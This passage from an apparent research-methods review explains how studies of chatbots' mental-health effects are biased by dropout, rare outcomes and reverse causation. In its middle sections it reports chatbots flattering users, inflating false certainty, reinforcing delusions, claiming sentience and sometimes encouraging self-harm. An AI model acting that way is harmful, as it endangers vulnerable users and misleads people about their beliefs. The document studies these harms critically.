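| Unharmed people who leave | 32 | 28.5 |
| Harmed among those who stay | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 8.5 of 170 (5%) |

A true difference of five percentage points has shrunk to 1.3. The dropout wouldn't look alarming in the published paper. The chatbot group lost 21% of its members, which is about average, and the odds ratio for leaving is about 1.5, the same as in the short waitlist trials that Jabir and colleagues pooled.

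Dropout can also exaggerate a harm. Dependent users have a reason to keep opening the app and may be happy to answer questions about it, while people who find the chatbot dull drop out. Suppose the chatbot group has 200 people and 20 of them (10%) are harmed, compared with 5% of controls. If 5% of the harmed users and 30% of the unharmed users leave, 19 of the remaining 145 are harmed, or 13.1%. With the controls still at 5%, the measured difference is about eight percentage points instead of five.

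This second pattern is a particular risk in surveys of enthusiasts. In the twelve-month survey of Character.AI users mentioned earlier, only 37% answered the second time, and those who had lost interest in chatbots may have been the least likely to reply. Dropout can also be higher in the group with the easier task. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 76% of the people who had to give up AI for two weeks answered the final survey, compared with 66% of the controls.

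### Keeping people, or finding them again

The best way to handle dropout is to reduce it. Researchers can pay participants for each questionnaire, whether or not they still use the chatbot, and tell them so at the start. This may help if people leave because answering isn't worth the trouble, but it won't bring back someone who finds the questions painful. The Hong Kong trial paid about $6.50 per valid questionnaire and still lost over a quarter of its chatbot group. Jabir and colleagues found no significant link between payment and dropout, but the payments weren't randomly assigned, and researchers may be more likely to offer money when they expect heavy losses.

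Researchers can also trace people who have left, or a random sample of them, and ask two or three questions by phone, including why they stopped. In the example, if they reached a random 20 of the 42 chatbot users who left and found that five had been harmed, they could estimate that about ten of the 42 had been. That would bring the group's rate back to roughly 10%. The estimate assumes that leavers who answer the phone are like those who don't. Staff should try just as hard to trace leavers from the control group, or they will find more harm in the chatbot group simply because they looked harder there.

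If participants consent at the beginning, researchers can later use linked records to check hospital admissions or prescriptions, even for people who have stopped replying. This works for harms that leave a record, such as a psychiatric emergency, but it misses others, such as a participant no longer phoning their sister. Comparing groups this way also assumes that both are equally likely to seek care when they need it. If a chatbot kept distressed people away from doctors, it would look safer in the records than it was.

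### Adjusting for the people who are still missing

Weighting uses the people who stayed to represent similar people who left. If half of the severely depressed participants left, each remaining one counts twice. Multiple imputation fills in each missing answer several times with plausible values, based on what similar participants said. Researchers analyze each completed dataset and combine the results, so the final estimate reflects the uncertainty about the missing answers.

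Both methods usually assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who left fared no differently from those who stayed. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", even though people who left can differ from those who stayed in any way the researchers recorded. The mixed-effects models in the Hong Kong and Clare studies make much the same assumption.

In the Hong Kong study, weighting and imputation could correct for the leavers' worse depression at the start, but not for an unrecorded harm that began later and made people leave. In the worked example, if harmed and unharmed users looked identical on every recorded measure, both methods would still put the rate of harm at about 6.3%. A brief weekly question would help a great deal. If someone reports in week ten that she has failed to cut down and drops out in week eleven, researchers can use her answer when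 estimating harm among those who left.

Many trials do less than this. Of the 29 trials that Gong and colleagues reviewed, 16 analyzed only the people who finished, as Guingrich and Graziano did in their Replika trial. The usual alternative is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all participants in their original groups. Eysenbach describes a version that assumes neutral or negative outcomes for everyone who left. That is cautious when testing whether a program helps, but when testing whether it harms, assuming a neutral outcome means counting everyone who left as unharmed. In the example, this would make the rates 5% and 4.3%, almost eliminating the difference.

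### Bounds

Best-case and worst-case bounds need no assumption about why people left. In the worst case for the chatbot, all 42 of its missing users were harmed and none of the 30 missing controls were:

(10 + 42) ÷ 200 − 8.5 ÷ 200 = 26% − 4.3% ≈ 22 points more harm

In the best case, it is the other way round:

10 ÷ 200 − (8.5 + 30) ÷ 200 = 5% − 19.3% ≈ 14 points less harm

So the data alone can't show whether the chatbot doubled the harm, quintupled it or prevented most of it. The gap between the bounds, about 36 percentage points, is the share missing from one group plus the share missing from the other. With 5% missing from each, it would be 10 points.

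Lee bounds are narrower. Researchers remove people from the group with less dropout until both groups have kept the same share. They calculate the effect twice, once after removing the people with the worst outcomes and once after removing those with the best. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used Lee bounds when dropout differed between groups in two of its four experiments, and the AI's advantage remained. In the worked example, removing 12 of the 170 remaining controls gives a range of about 1 to 6 extra points of harm.

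That looks far more useful, but it depends on assuming that the chatbot never makes anyone less likely to leave. The result also applies only to people who would have stayed in either group. It leaves out those who left because of the chatbot, who may be the ones it harmed most.

A more practical approach is to vary the assumption and report how the difference between the groups changes. If the missing controls fared like the controls who stayed, the difference is 1.3 points when the missing chatbot users were harmed at the same rate as those who stayed, 2.7 points at twice that rate, and 5.3 points at four times that rate. Readers can then judge whether a fourfold rate is believable, and twenty phone calls to people who left would give them some evidence.

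## Detecting delusions and other rare, severe harms

Even a trial with no dropouts could miss a severe harm if the harm was rare enough. Chatbots may occasionally push someone into a delusion, a manic episode or a suicidal crisis, and a trial with a few hundred participants can't show how often this happens.

### The rule of three

Suppose *n* people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them develops a delusion. The true rate may still be above zero. If each person had a probability *p* of developing one, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

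(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of the n people using a chatbot in a trial develops a delusion, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If none of the 106 people assigned to Therabot had developed a delusion, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.8%, or about one user in 35. Pooling trials lowers the limit, but not enough to rule out rare harms. The 14 trials in the meta-analysis by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 2,375 participants. If half of them used a chatbot and none became delusional, the limit would be about 0.25%, or 2,500 people in every million users.

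According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though these groups partly overlap. If each trial participant had a 0.07% chance of an episode, a trial would need about 4,300 chatbot users for a 95% chance of including even one. A single case would be weak evidence that the chatbot caused harm, since it might have happened anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%, the trial would need about 34,000 people in each group.

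OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who showed signs in a given week, which includes people who have been ill for years. It is therefore not an incidence, the number of new cases over a set period among people who were previously well. The same weekly figure could mean that 0.07% of users are affected over a year, if the same 700 people in every million show signs each week, or about 3.6%, if a different 700 do so every week.

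The count may also include people who are well. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives from its detection system, as with a test for any rare condition. If 0.05% of users showed signs, and the system caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, it would report 0.07%. More than 40% of the people it flagged would be false alarms.

The estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Some people would be psychotic or manic in any given week even if chatbots had never existed, and OpenAI offers no comparison with similar people who don't use them. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) applies the 0.07% to 800 million weekly users and gets about half a million people with signs of psychosis or mania. That figure is a reasonable guide to how many users may need a careful response, but it doesn't measure how many people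 ChatGPT has harmed.

### The people trials leave out

Trials of mental health chatbots usually screen out people with psychosis, mania or a suicidal crisis. This is sensible, because an untested chatbot could endanger them. But they are probably also the people it is most likely to harm, and nobody screens them out when the product goes on sale.

Suppose 1% of the public is vulnerable, and using a chatbot for a year gives 5% of them a delusion, compared with 0.01% of everyone else. The rate among the public would be about 0.06%, but in a trial that excluded everyone vulnerable it would be 0.01%. The trial would understate the public's risk sixfold, however many people it recruited. The rule of three has the same limitation, since its upper limit applies only to people like those in the trial.

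### Agreeable chatbots and certainty

Milder distortions of belief are common enough for ordinary experiments to detect. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their best guess and how confident they were, and the chatbot gave them more numbers as evidence. The rule was that all three numbers were even. It was discovered by 29.5% of the people who got random even numbers, but only 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions about which numbers to choose. This ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as chatbots instructed to be sycophantic.

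To see why, suppose someone guesses "even numbers going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12. Suppose also that only one in 20 sets of even numbers would fit that guess by luck. If the chatbot had picked at random, each fitting set would multiply the odds in favor of the guess by 20, so two of them would raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 400 to 1. But if the chatbot picked the numbers *because* they fit, they are not evidence for the guess. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even perfectly rational people who didn't know this would each grow more certain, while the group got no closer to the truth.

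Dropout makes the confidence results less reliable. Of the people who got random numbers, 16.1% left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses.

Sycophancy can also affect how people see their own quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot. People with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than people with a less agreeable one, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. The experiment had no group without a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports a similar pattern for politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and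 certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots made them less so.

The best evidence against alarm comes from an experiment that included a group without a chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Their chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the choice a person was leaning towards than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 SD, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. Even a deliberately more sycophantic version did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. People who used the ordinary version became more confident, but they also did better on questions with correct answers, so some of that confidence was justified.

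Few people tie much of their identity to a hypothetical portfolio, so the result may not apply to someone who suspects a spouse of plotting. But there is also little sign that certainty grows with repeated conversations about personal matters. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, certainty after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly. In their separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

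These experiments show that a very agreeable chatbot can briefly make people more certain. None of them shows this certainty developing into a delusion, a fixed belief that doesn't yield to contrary evidence.

### What chat logs can show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines much more severe cases. It covers 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. An AI model labeled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human readers in 78% of a test sample. The model labeled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages as claiming or implying that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages.

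Logs like these record what a chatbot wrote to someone with a delusion, and in what order. They can't show how common such cases are, because many participants came from a support group and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The researchers also didn't compare the participants with heavy users who stayed well. The paper gives the share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. If chatbots flatter everyone that often, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded.

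The evidence on suicide has similar gaps. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three suicides or suicide attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed, but news reports can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. The evidence that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously is firmer. In the logs of the 19 users, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10% of the messages that expressed suicidal thoughts.

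### Case reports

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then began discussing deeply personal matters with it. Over eight weeks he became manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he could protect Europe from American tariffs with a method he had found for predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time. A four-week trial would have ended halfway through the period in which he became manic.

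As Østergaard concludes, the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But a first manic episode often occurs in a person's twenties without any chatbot use, and we can't know what would have happened during those eight weeks without ChatGPT.

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues report on a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis or mania who came to believe she was in contact with her dead brother. According to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the chatbot told her, "You're not crazy." She later resumed using the chatbot and relapsed. A relapse after renewed exposure usually strengthens the case that the exposure is the cause, but she had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians did not consider the chatbot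 the primary cause but thought it contributed to the patient's decline.

Collecting more case reports won't show how often chatbot users develop psychotic symptoms. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes 35 cases in which such symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. But as Augustin and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many people who used chatbots just as heavily stayed well.

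### Psychiatric records

Health records cover far more people than news reports do, and they aren't limited to cases that interest journalists. Danish psychiatrists searched the notes of 53,974 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings. They found 126 patients with at least one match, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, including 11 with delusions. Another 32 had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company when lonely. Clinicians had not routinely asked about chatbots, so the search probably missed cases. The researchers also said the notes were not evidence that chatbots caused the harm.

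In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychosis who had used chatbots for harmless purposes such as finding recipes. A trial that excluded people with a history of psychosis might therefore have admitted many of the 28 shortly before they fell ill.

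The team judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after the release in May 2024 of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. This timing suggests that GPT-4o may have contributed, but the two years after its release made up more than half of the study period, and chatbots were also becoming more popular.

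Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, but the agreement means very little because their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of one week's users and of messages. The Danish result, 38 out of 53,974, also matches OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence.

Clinicians' impressions vary. The Vanderbilt team began its search after seeing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In an article from Harvard (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous says he expected a wave of such patients that never came. Both accounts are plausible, because if a large medical center recorded 28 cases in more than three years, many psychiatrists would see none.

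### Which came first?

Augustin and colleagues propose that a chatbot and a user can strengthen a delusion together, which they call an "amplification spiral". A user mentions a suspicion, perhaps that a neighbor is watching the house. The chatbot repeats the user's wording, agrees, and adds details that fit what it knows of the user's life. The user comes back more certain and states the suspicion more firmly, which may draw more agreement. A friend would eventually object or get tired, but a chatbot can continue all night. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* likewise describes a minority of users gradually developing strange convictions over days or weeks, with no single tipping point.

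Researchers have some evidence for the separate parts of this account. Chatbots mirror users' language and agree too readily, and the number experiment shows how agreement can produce false confidence. But nobody has shown that these parts combine to cause delusions. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) call their version of the mechanism provisional and give the user's existing vulnerabilities a central role.

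The rival explanation is reverse causation, in which people who are already becoming ill talk more to chatbots. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that early psychosis is confusing and that people in it are "hungry for answers". Mania also keeps people awake and talkative, and chatbots are available all night. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and new technologies into their delusions. On this view, someone who believes ChatGPT has chosen them might have believed the same of a television presenter before chatbots existed.

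Unlike a television presenter, though, a chatbot replies, and Carlbring and Andersson accept that sycophantic replies may reinforce psychotic thinking. Sheffield also thinks chatbots could make early psychosis worse. Someone could turn to a chatbot because of an illness that the chatbot then worsens, which would fit the 18 Vanderbilt cases in which symptoms came first. For such patients, timing can help researchers judge how much worse they became than they would have been without the chatbot. If a man's use rises only after a week of barely sleeping, mania probably came first. If he had been talking to the chatbot for hours a day for months before his sleep or beliefs changed, the chatbot is a more plausible cause.

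### Incident reporting

Østergaard wants research to start with case reports from clinicians, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. A reporting system could collect the same facts for each case: the product and version, hours of use, when sleep and beliefs first changed, any drug use or earlier illness, and the chat log if the patient agrees. Reviewers would then merge duplicates and look for clusters, such as several similar delusions soon after a company updated its model.

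Reports tend to increase after publicity, even if the harm doesn't, and like published case reports they can't give a rate. They can also present a possible link as a cause. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, covers the Danish study. Its automatically generated explanation is that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening mental health, although the Danish researchers had specifically said they could not show this. News coverage can contain the same error. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, describes a paper that links extensive use to severe harm, but the headline is that chatbots "appear to be causing" it.

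### Case-control studies

A case-control study starts with people who already have the illness, so it needs far fewer participants than a trial. Researchers recruit people with a first episode of psychosis, along with people of similar age and background who are well. They then compare how much each group used chatbots *before* the first symptoms. For example:

| | First-episode psychosis | Well |
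|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot use beforehand | 60 | 60 |
| Little or no use | 140 | 340 |

odds ratio = (60 × 340) ÷ (140 × 60) ≈ 2.4

For a rare illness, this means heavy users were about 2.4 times as likely to fall ill. If one person in 2,000 had a first episode each year, researchers would have to follow 400,000 people for a year to find the same number of cases, 200.

Differences in memory can bias comparisons between cases and controls. A family that has read about "AI psychosis" will search the past year for signs of heavy use, while a healthy person may forget a month of late-night conversations. Dated chat logs are more reliable than recall. Controls must also come from the same population as the cases. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health, depending partly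 on whether the survey covered the public or only chatbot users, and notes that there are few estimates for patients. Choosing controls from the wrong group could therefore create a false difference in chatbot use or hide a real one. Researchers can ignore use in the last few months before diagnosis to reduce reverse causation, in which early illness increases chatbot use, but some illnesses begin much earlier.

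### Comparing a person's own weeks

Heavy users may differ from light users in genes, upbringing or personality. Researchers can control for such lasting differences by comparing each person with themselves at different times. They find people who have had a delusional episode, use logs to divide each person's year into weeks of high and low use, and compare how often episodes began in each.

Suppose 100 people each had 10 high-use weeks and 40 low-use weeks. If use made no difference, about 20 of the 100 episodes would begin in high-use weeks. If 40 did, the weekly rate would be about 2.7 times as high during heavy use:

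(40 ÷ 10) ÷ (60 ÷ 40) ≈ 2.7

This design can't correct for things that change from week to week. A bereavement, a drug binge or early mania could increase both chatbot use and the risk of an episode. An episode can also reduce later use, if relatives take the phone away, for instance. Counting those later weeks as ordinary low-use weeks would exaggerate the chatbot's risk. And if harm accumulates over months, an episode may begin in a week of light use after a long period of heavy use, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

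### Linking usage logs to health records

With users' consent, an independent organization could match their chatbot logs to hospital and prescription records. Researchers would start with people who had no record of psychosis, measure their chatbot use each month, and see who later received a first diagnosis or an antipsychotic. Denmark would be a good place to try this. A personal identification number connects each resident's records across national registers, with hospital data going back to 1977 and prescription data to 1994 (*Treatment profiles and trajectories surrounding the diagnosis of major depressive disorder*). If one person in 2,000 had a first episode each year, linking 100,000 users' records would capture about 50 cases a year.

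Companies control the logs, and a log from one product misses conversations on another. Health records have gaps as well. *Identifying Psychosis Episodes in Psychiatric Admission Notes* states that psychosis often goes undiagnosed and that people may delay seeking care because they don't realize they are ill. If someone's illness begins in March, their chatbot use jumps in April and a doctor diagnoses them in July, the records will make it look as though the heavy use came before the illness. Researchers could check the logs for earlier signs, such as messages at all hours or a new and strange belief. But they would have logs only from people who agreed to share them, and someone who is starting to feel watched is unlikely to do so.

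## Studying people who already use chatbots

Loneliness and isolation are far more common than psychosis, so researchers can look for them among ordinary chatbot users without searching hospital records. But most trials have given a chatbot to people who hadn't sought one out, so to learn the effects of years of voluntary use, researchers have to study people who chose to use chatbots on their own.

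### Why new users aren't enough

A trial that gives a chatbot to new users estimates the effect of starting to use it at a researcher's request. People who choose to download a companion app may react differently. In the three-week Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano, the people who most wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers did not randomly assign the desire for connection, so this pattern can't establish causation.

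Suppose a chatbot makes the 10% of people who most want company lonelier by 0.5 SD and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect in a trial of volunteers from the general public would be 0.05 SD, which few trials could detect. If such people make up half of the chatbot's customers, the average effect on customers would be 0.25 SD.

Newcomers also haven't had time to form habits. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 70% of the people in the four-week ChatGPT experiment had never used voice mode before.

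A deactivation experiment avoids both problems by recruiting existing users and paying a random half of them to stop for a set time. However, taking a break isn't the reverse of starting. If a man's friends stopped inviting him out during two years of nightly conversations with a chatbot, two weeks without it won't bring them back, and the experiment will understate the harm. A woman who relies on ChatGPT at work may be miserable during two weeks without it, even though using it never harmed her. Neither kind of trial can show how users would have fared if they had never started.

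### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* describes an experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users from May to July 2026. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to go without them for one day. The control group's one-day break was meant to keep the two groups' expectations and dropout rates similar.

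A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Someone could still use another assistant on a phone without being detected, unless they admitted it.

Few of these people treated ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent use, a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

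| Outcome | Two-week group compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | 0.10 SD lower (p = 0.028) |
| Loneliness two weeks after use resumed | 0.16 SD lower (p = 0.016) |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 SD higher (p = 0.019) |
| Sense of social support | 0.10 SD higher (p = 0.015) |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 SD higher, not significant |
| Emotional state and general well-being | No significant difference |

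In short daily surveys, the two-week group also reported interacting with more people, and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. The gap in time spent socializing widened too, but the average difference was not significant, so the paper's abstract is slightly too strong when it says this group spent more time socializing. The groups also did not differ significantly in how long they worked.

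The researchers suggest that social displacement explains why giving up a productivity tool would make people less lonely. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked AI, and small exchanges like these can help people feel connected. But only 7.7% of the two-week group's written responses described turning to people in this way. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, about as many as reported an improvement.

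### How strong is that result?

A fall of 0.10 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero. The team had recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. When a study finds a significant effect much smaller than the one it was designed to detect, the estimate tends to be too large, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance.

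The benefit of 0.16 SD at the follow-up doesn't show that the effect grew after people went back to AI, because its interval, roughly 0.03 to 0.30 SD, overlaps heavily with the earlier one. The lasting benefit is also hard to explain. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the controls did, but ChatGPT usage data from the 326 people who shared it showed no significant difference. If the group's use had returned to normal, the lasting benefit must have come from something else, such as friendships they had revived, or from the way they answered the questionnaires.

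Participants all knew how long they had to go without AI, and they rated their own loneliness. Someone who gives up AI for two weeks may treat it as a detox, make plans with friends, and hope to report an improvement. Paying people to give up podcasts might have a similar effect. But a general wish to report good news should also have raised scores for emotional state and well-being, which barely changed. Expectation is therefore a less convincing explanation, though still a possible one.

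People in the two-week group earned an $80 bonus if they complied, and controls earned $5.71 for their single day. The money probably didn't make anyone less lonely, but people who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week never entered the experiment, and they may include those who depend on it most.

Dropout was also uneven. At the end of the two weeks, 86% of the people who had to give up AI completed the survey, compared with 74% of the controls. If the missing people in the two-week group resembled those who stayed, the missing controls would have to be about 0.39 SD less lonely than the remaining controls to erase the difference of 0.10 SD (0.10 ÷ 0.257, the share of controls missing). That could happen if contented, busy people were more likely to skip the survey, but it would be a large gap. The team got similar results when it reweighted the data to account for dropout, but reweighting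 can correct only for differences the team had recorded.

Of those who finished, 81% of the two-week group followed the rules fully, compared with 92% of the controls. If AI use does cause loneliness, complete abstinence would probably have had a somewhat larger effect than the team measured.

The larger benefit for people with older ChatGPT accounts is hard to interpret, because nobody randomly assigned account age, and people who signed up early may differ from later users in many ways. The effect did not vary with how much time people spent with AI each day. If AI made people lonely by taking up hours they would have spent with friends, the heaviest users should have gained the most from stopping. The result fits better with the idea that AI replaces brief, particular requests to other people.

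### A year with Character.AI

People who talk to invented characters may have different experiences from people who use ChatGPT for work. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about twelve months later. Most of the dropout occurred because about 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website through which the team recruited them. The people who returned had started with lower well-being and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't, so the second survey did not simply capture the most enthusiastic users.

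The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed to them. None of these measures at the start of the study had a significant direct association with well-being a year later, and the estimate for intensity was −0.03 SD. "Direct" here means that the researchers adjusted for chatbot use at the second survey, so the estimates leave out any association that comes from people continuing to use chatbots.

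The team did find an indirect association through continued use:

0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

People who were 1 SD above average in intensity at the start tended to be 0.42 SD above average a year later. Each SD of intensity at that point was associated with 0.08 SD lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives about −0.03 SD for the full path from initial intensity to well-being. The equivalent paths for companionship (judged from people's own descriptions) and for disclosure were about −0.02 SD.

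A further calculation tested social displacement. Each SD of intensity at the second survey went with 0.17 SD less time with other people in person, and each SD of that time went with well-being 0.14 SD higher:

(−0.17) × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Less in-person contact explained under a third of the association between chatbot use and lower well-being, according to the abstract's own figures, although the abstract states that it "mainly" explained the links. After the researchers accounted for in-person contact, an association of −0.06 SD remained. It was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was zero.

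These effects are all small, but a bigger problem is that the order in which they occurred is unclear. The researchers measured later chatbot use, in-person contact and later well-being in the same survey, and they hadn't asked about in-person contact at the start. A user might lose her job in month ten, stop seeing her colleagues, feel worse, and start talking to chatbots in the afternoons. Her answers in month twelve would look the same as those of someone whose chatbot use had reduced her contact with friends. Adjusting for her well-being a year earlier wouldn't help, because she lost her job after it was measured.

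The team tried to address this with a simulation. They estimated each person's use between the surveys as a weighted average of the two measurements, and repeated the analysis with different weights. The association between use and well-being stayed negative, which they took as a sign that it was robust. But it weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. This could mean that recent use does more harm than use a year ago, or that people use chatbots more when they feel worse. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations without an actual measurement between the surveys.

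A third survey would help. If heavy use in January predicted less contact with friends in June, after adjusting for contact in January, and less contact in June predicted lower well-being in December, the order would at least fit displacement. A job loss in the spring could still mislead the researchers, but they could ask about it.

In the earlier Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, which measured everything at a single point in time, the link between seeking companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. But more intensive use overall was associated with *higher* well-being, the opposite of the pattern in the twelve-month survey. One reason may be that the intensity scale includes how proud people are to tell others they use chatbots, as well as how long they chat. Happy, confident people may score higher on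 pride.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the link between companionship use and well-being depended on how many close friends and relatives people had, and found no evidence that it did. Stanford HAI's headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) is misleading because a single survey can't show that loneliness worsened, and this one did not find a stronger link among people with little human support. The two Character.AI studies recruited by the same rules over overlapping periods, so they probably share many participants and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

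### Does loneliness or chatbot use come first?

Repeated surveys give a better idea of the order. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. They questioned people four times, at four-month intervals, about their social use of chatbots and their loneliness. In its simplest form, this kind of analysis fits two equations:

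later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = *c* × earlier chatbot use + *d* × earlier loneliness

If *b* is above zero, people who use chatbots more become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If *d* is above zero, lonely people later increase their use, which is reverse causation.

Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, isolation and chatbot use each predicted the other later. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

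Dunn's explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* is that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would be unlikely to shift it, while feelings of isolation change more easily. That is plausible, but a single question is also a noisier measure. Someone who is deeply isolated may happen to give a mild answer one day, and adjusting for that answer removes only part of their earlier isolation. The rest can later look like an effect of chatbot use, even if the isolation actually led to the chatbot use.

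The study has considerable limits. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and that only 26% to 30% used chatbots socially at any one time. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, such as breakups and moving house, and found that these did not predict more chatbot use. This weakens one rival explanation, though participants might not have counted a slow decline in their health or marriage as an event. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. The Association for Psychological Science's article is less careful, stating that increased use "led to" isolation.

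Loneliness and chatbot use can each increase the other without producing a spiral. Suppose 1 SD of extra loneliness raises chatbot use by 0.1 SD four months later, and 1 SD of extra use raises loneliness by 0.1 SD four months after that. If a breakup made someone 1 SD lonelier, the resulting chatbot use would add only 0.01 SD of loneliness (0.1 × 0.1). A spiral would require much stronger effects, which may exist for a few people even if they don't on average.

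### Reddit posts and ChatGPT records

Surveys depend on people's own accounts of how they feel. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead examined what Replika users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They identified users by phrases such as "my Replika" and matched 1,984 of them with people who had shown similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress beforehand. The comparison groups posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither.

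The researchers compared the changes in each group:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

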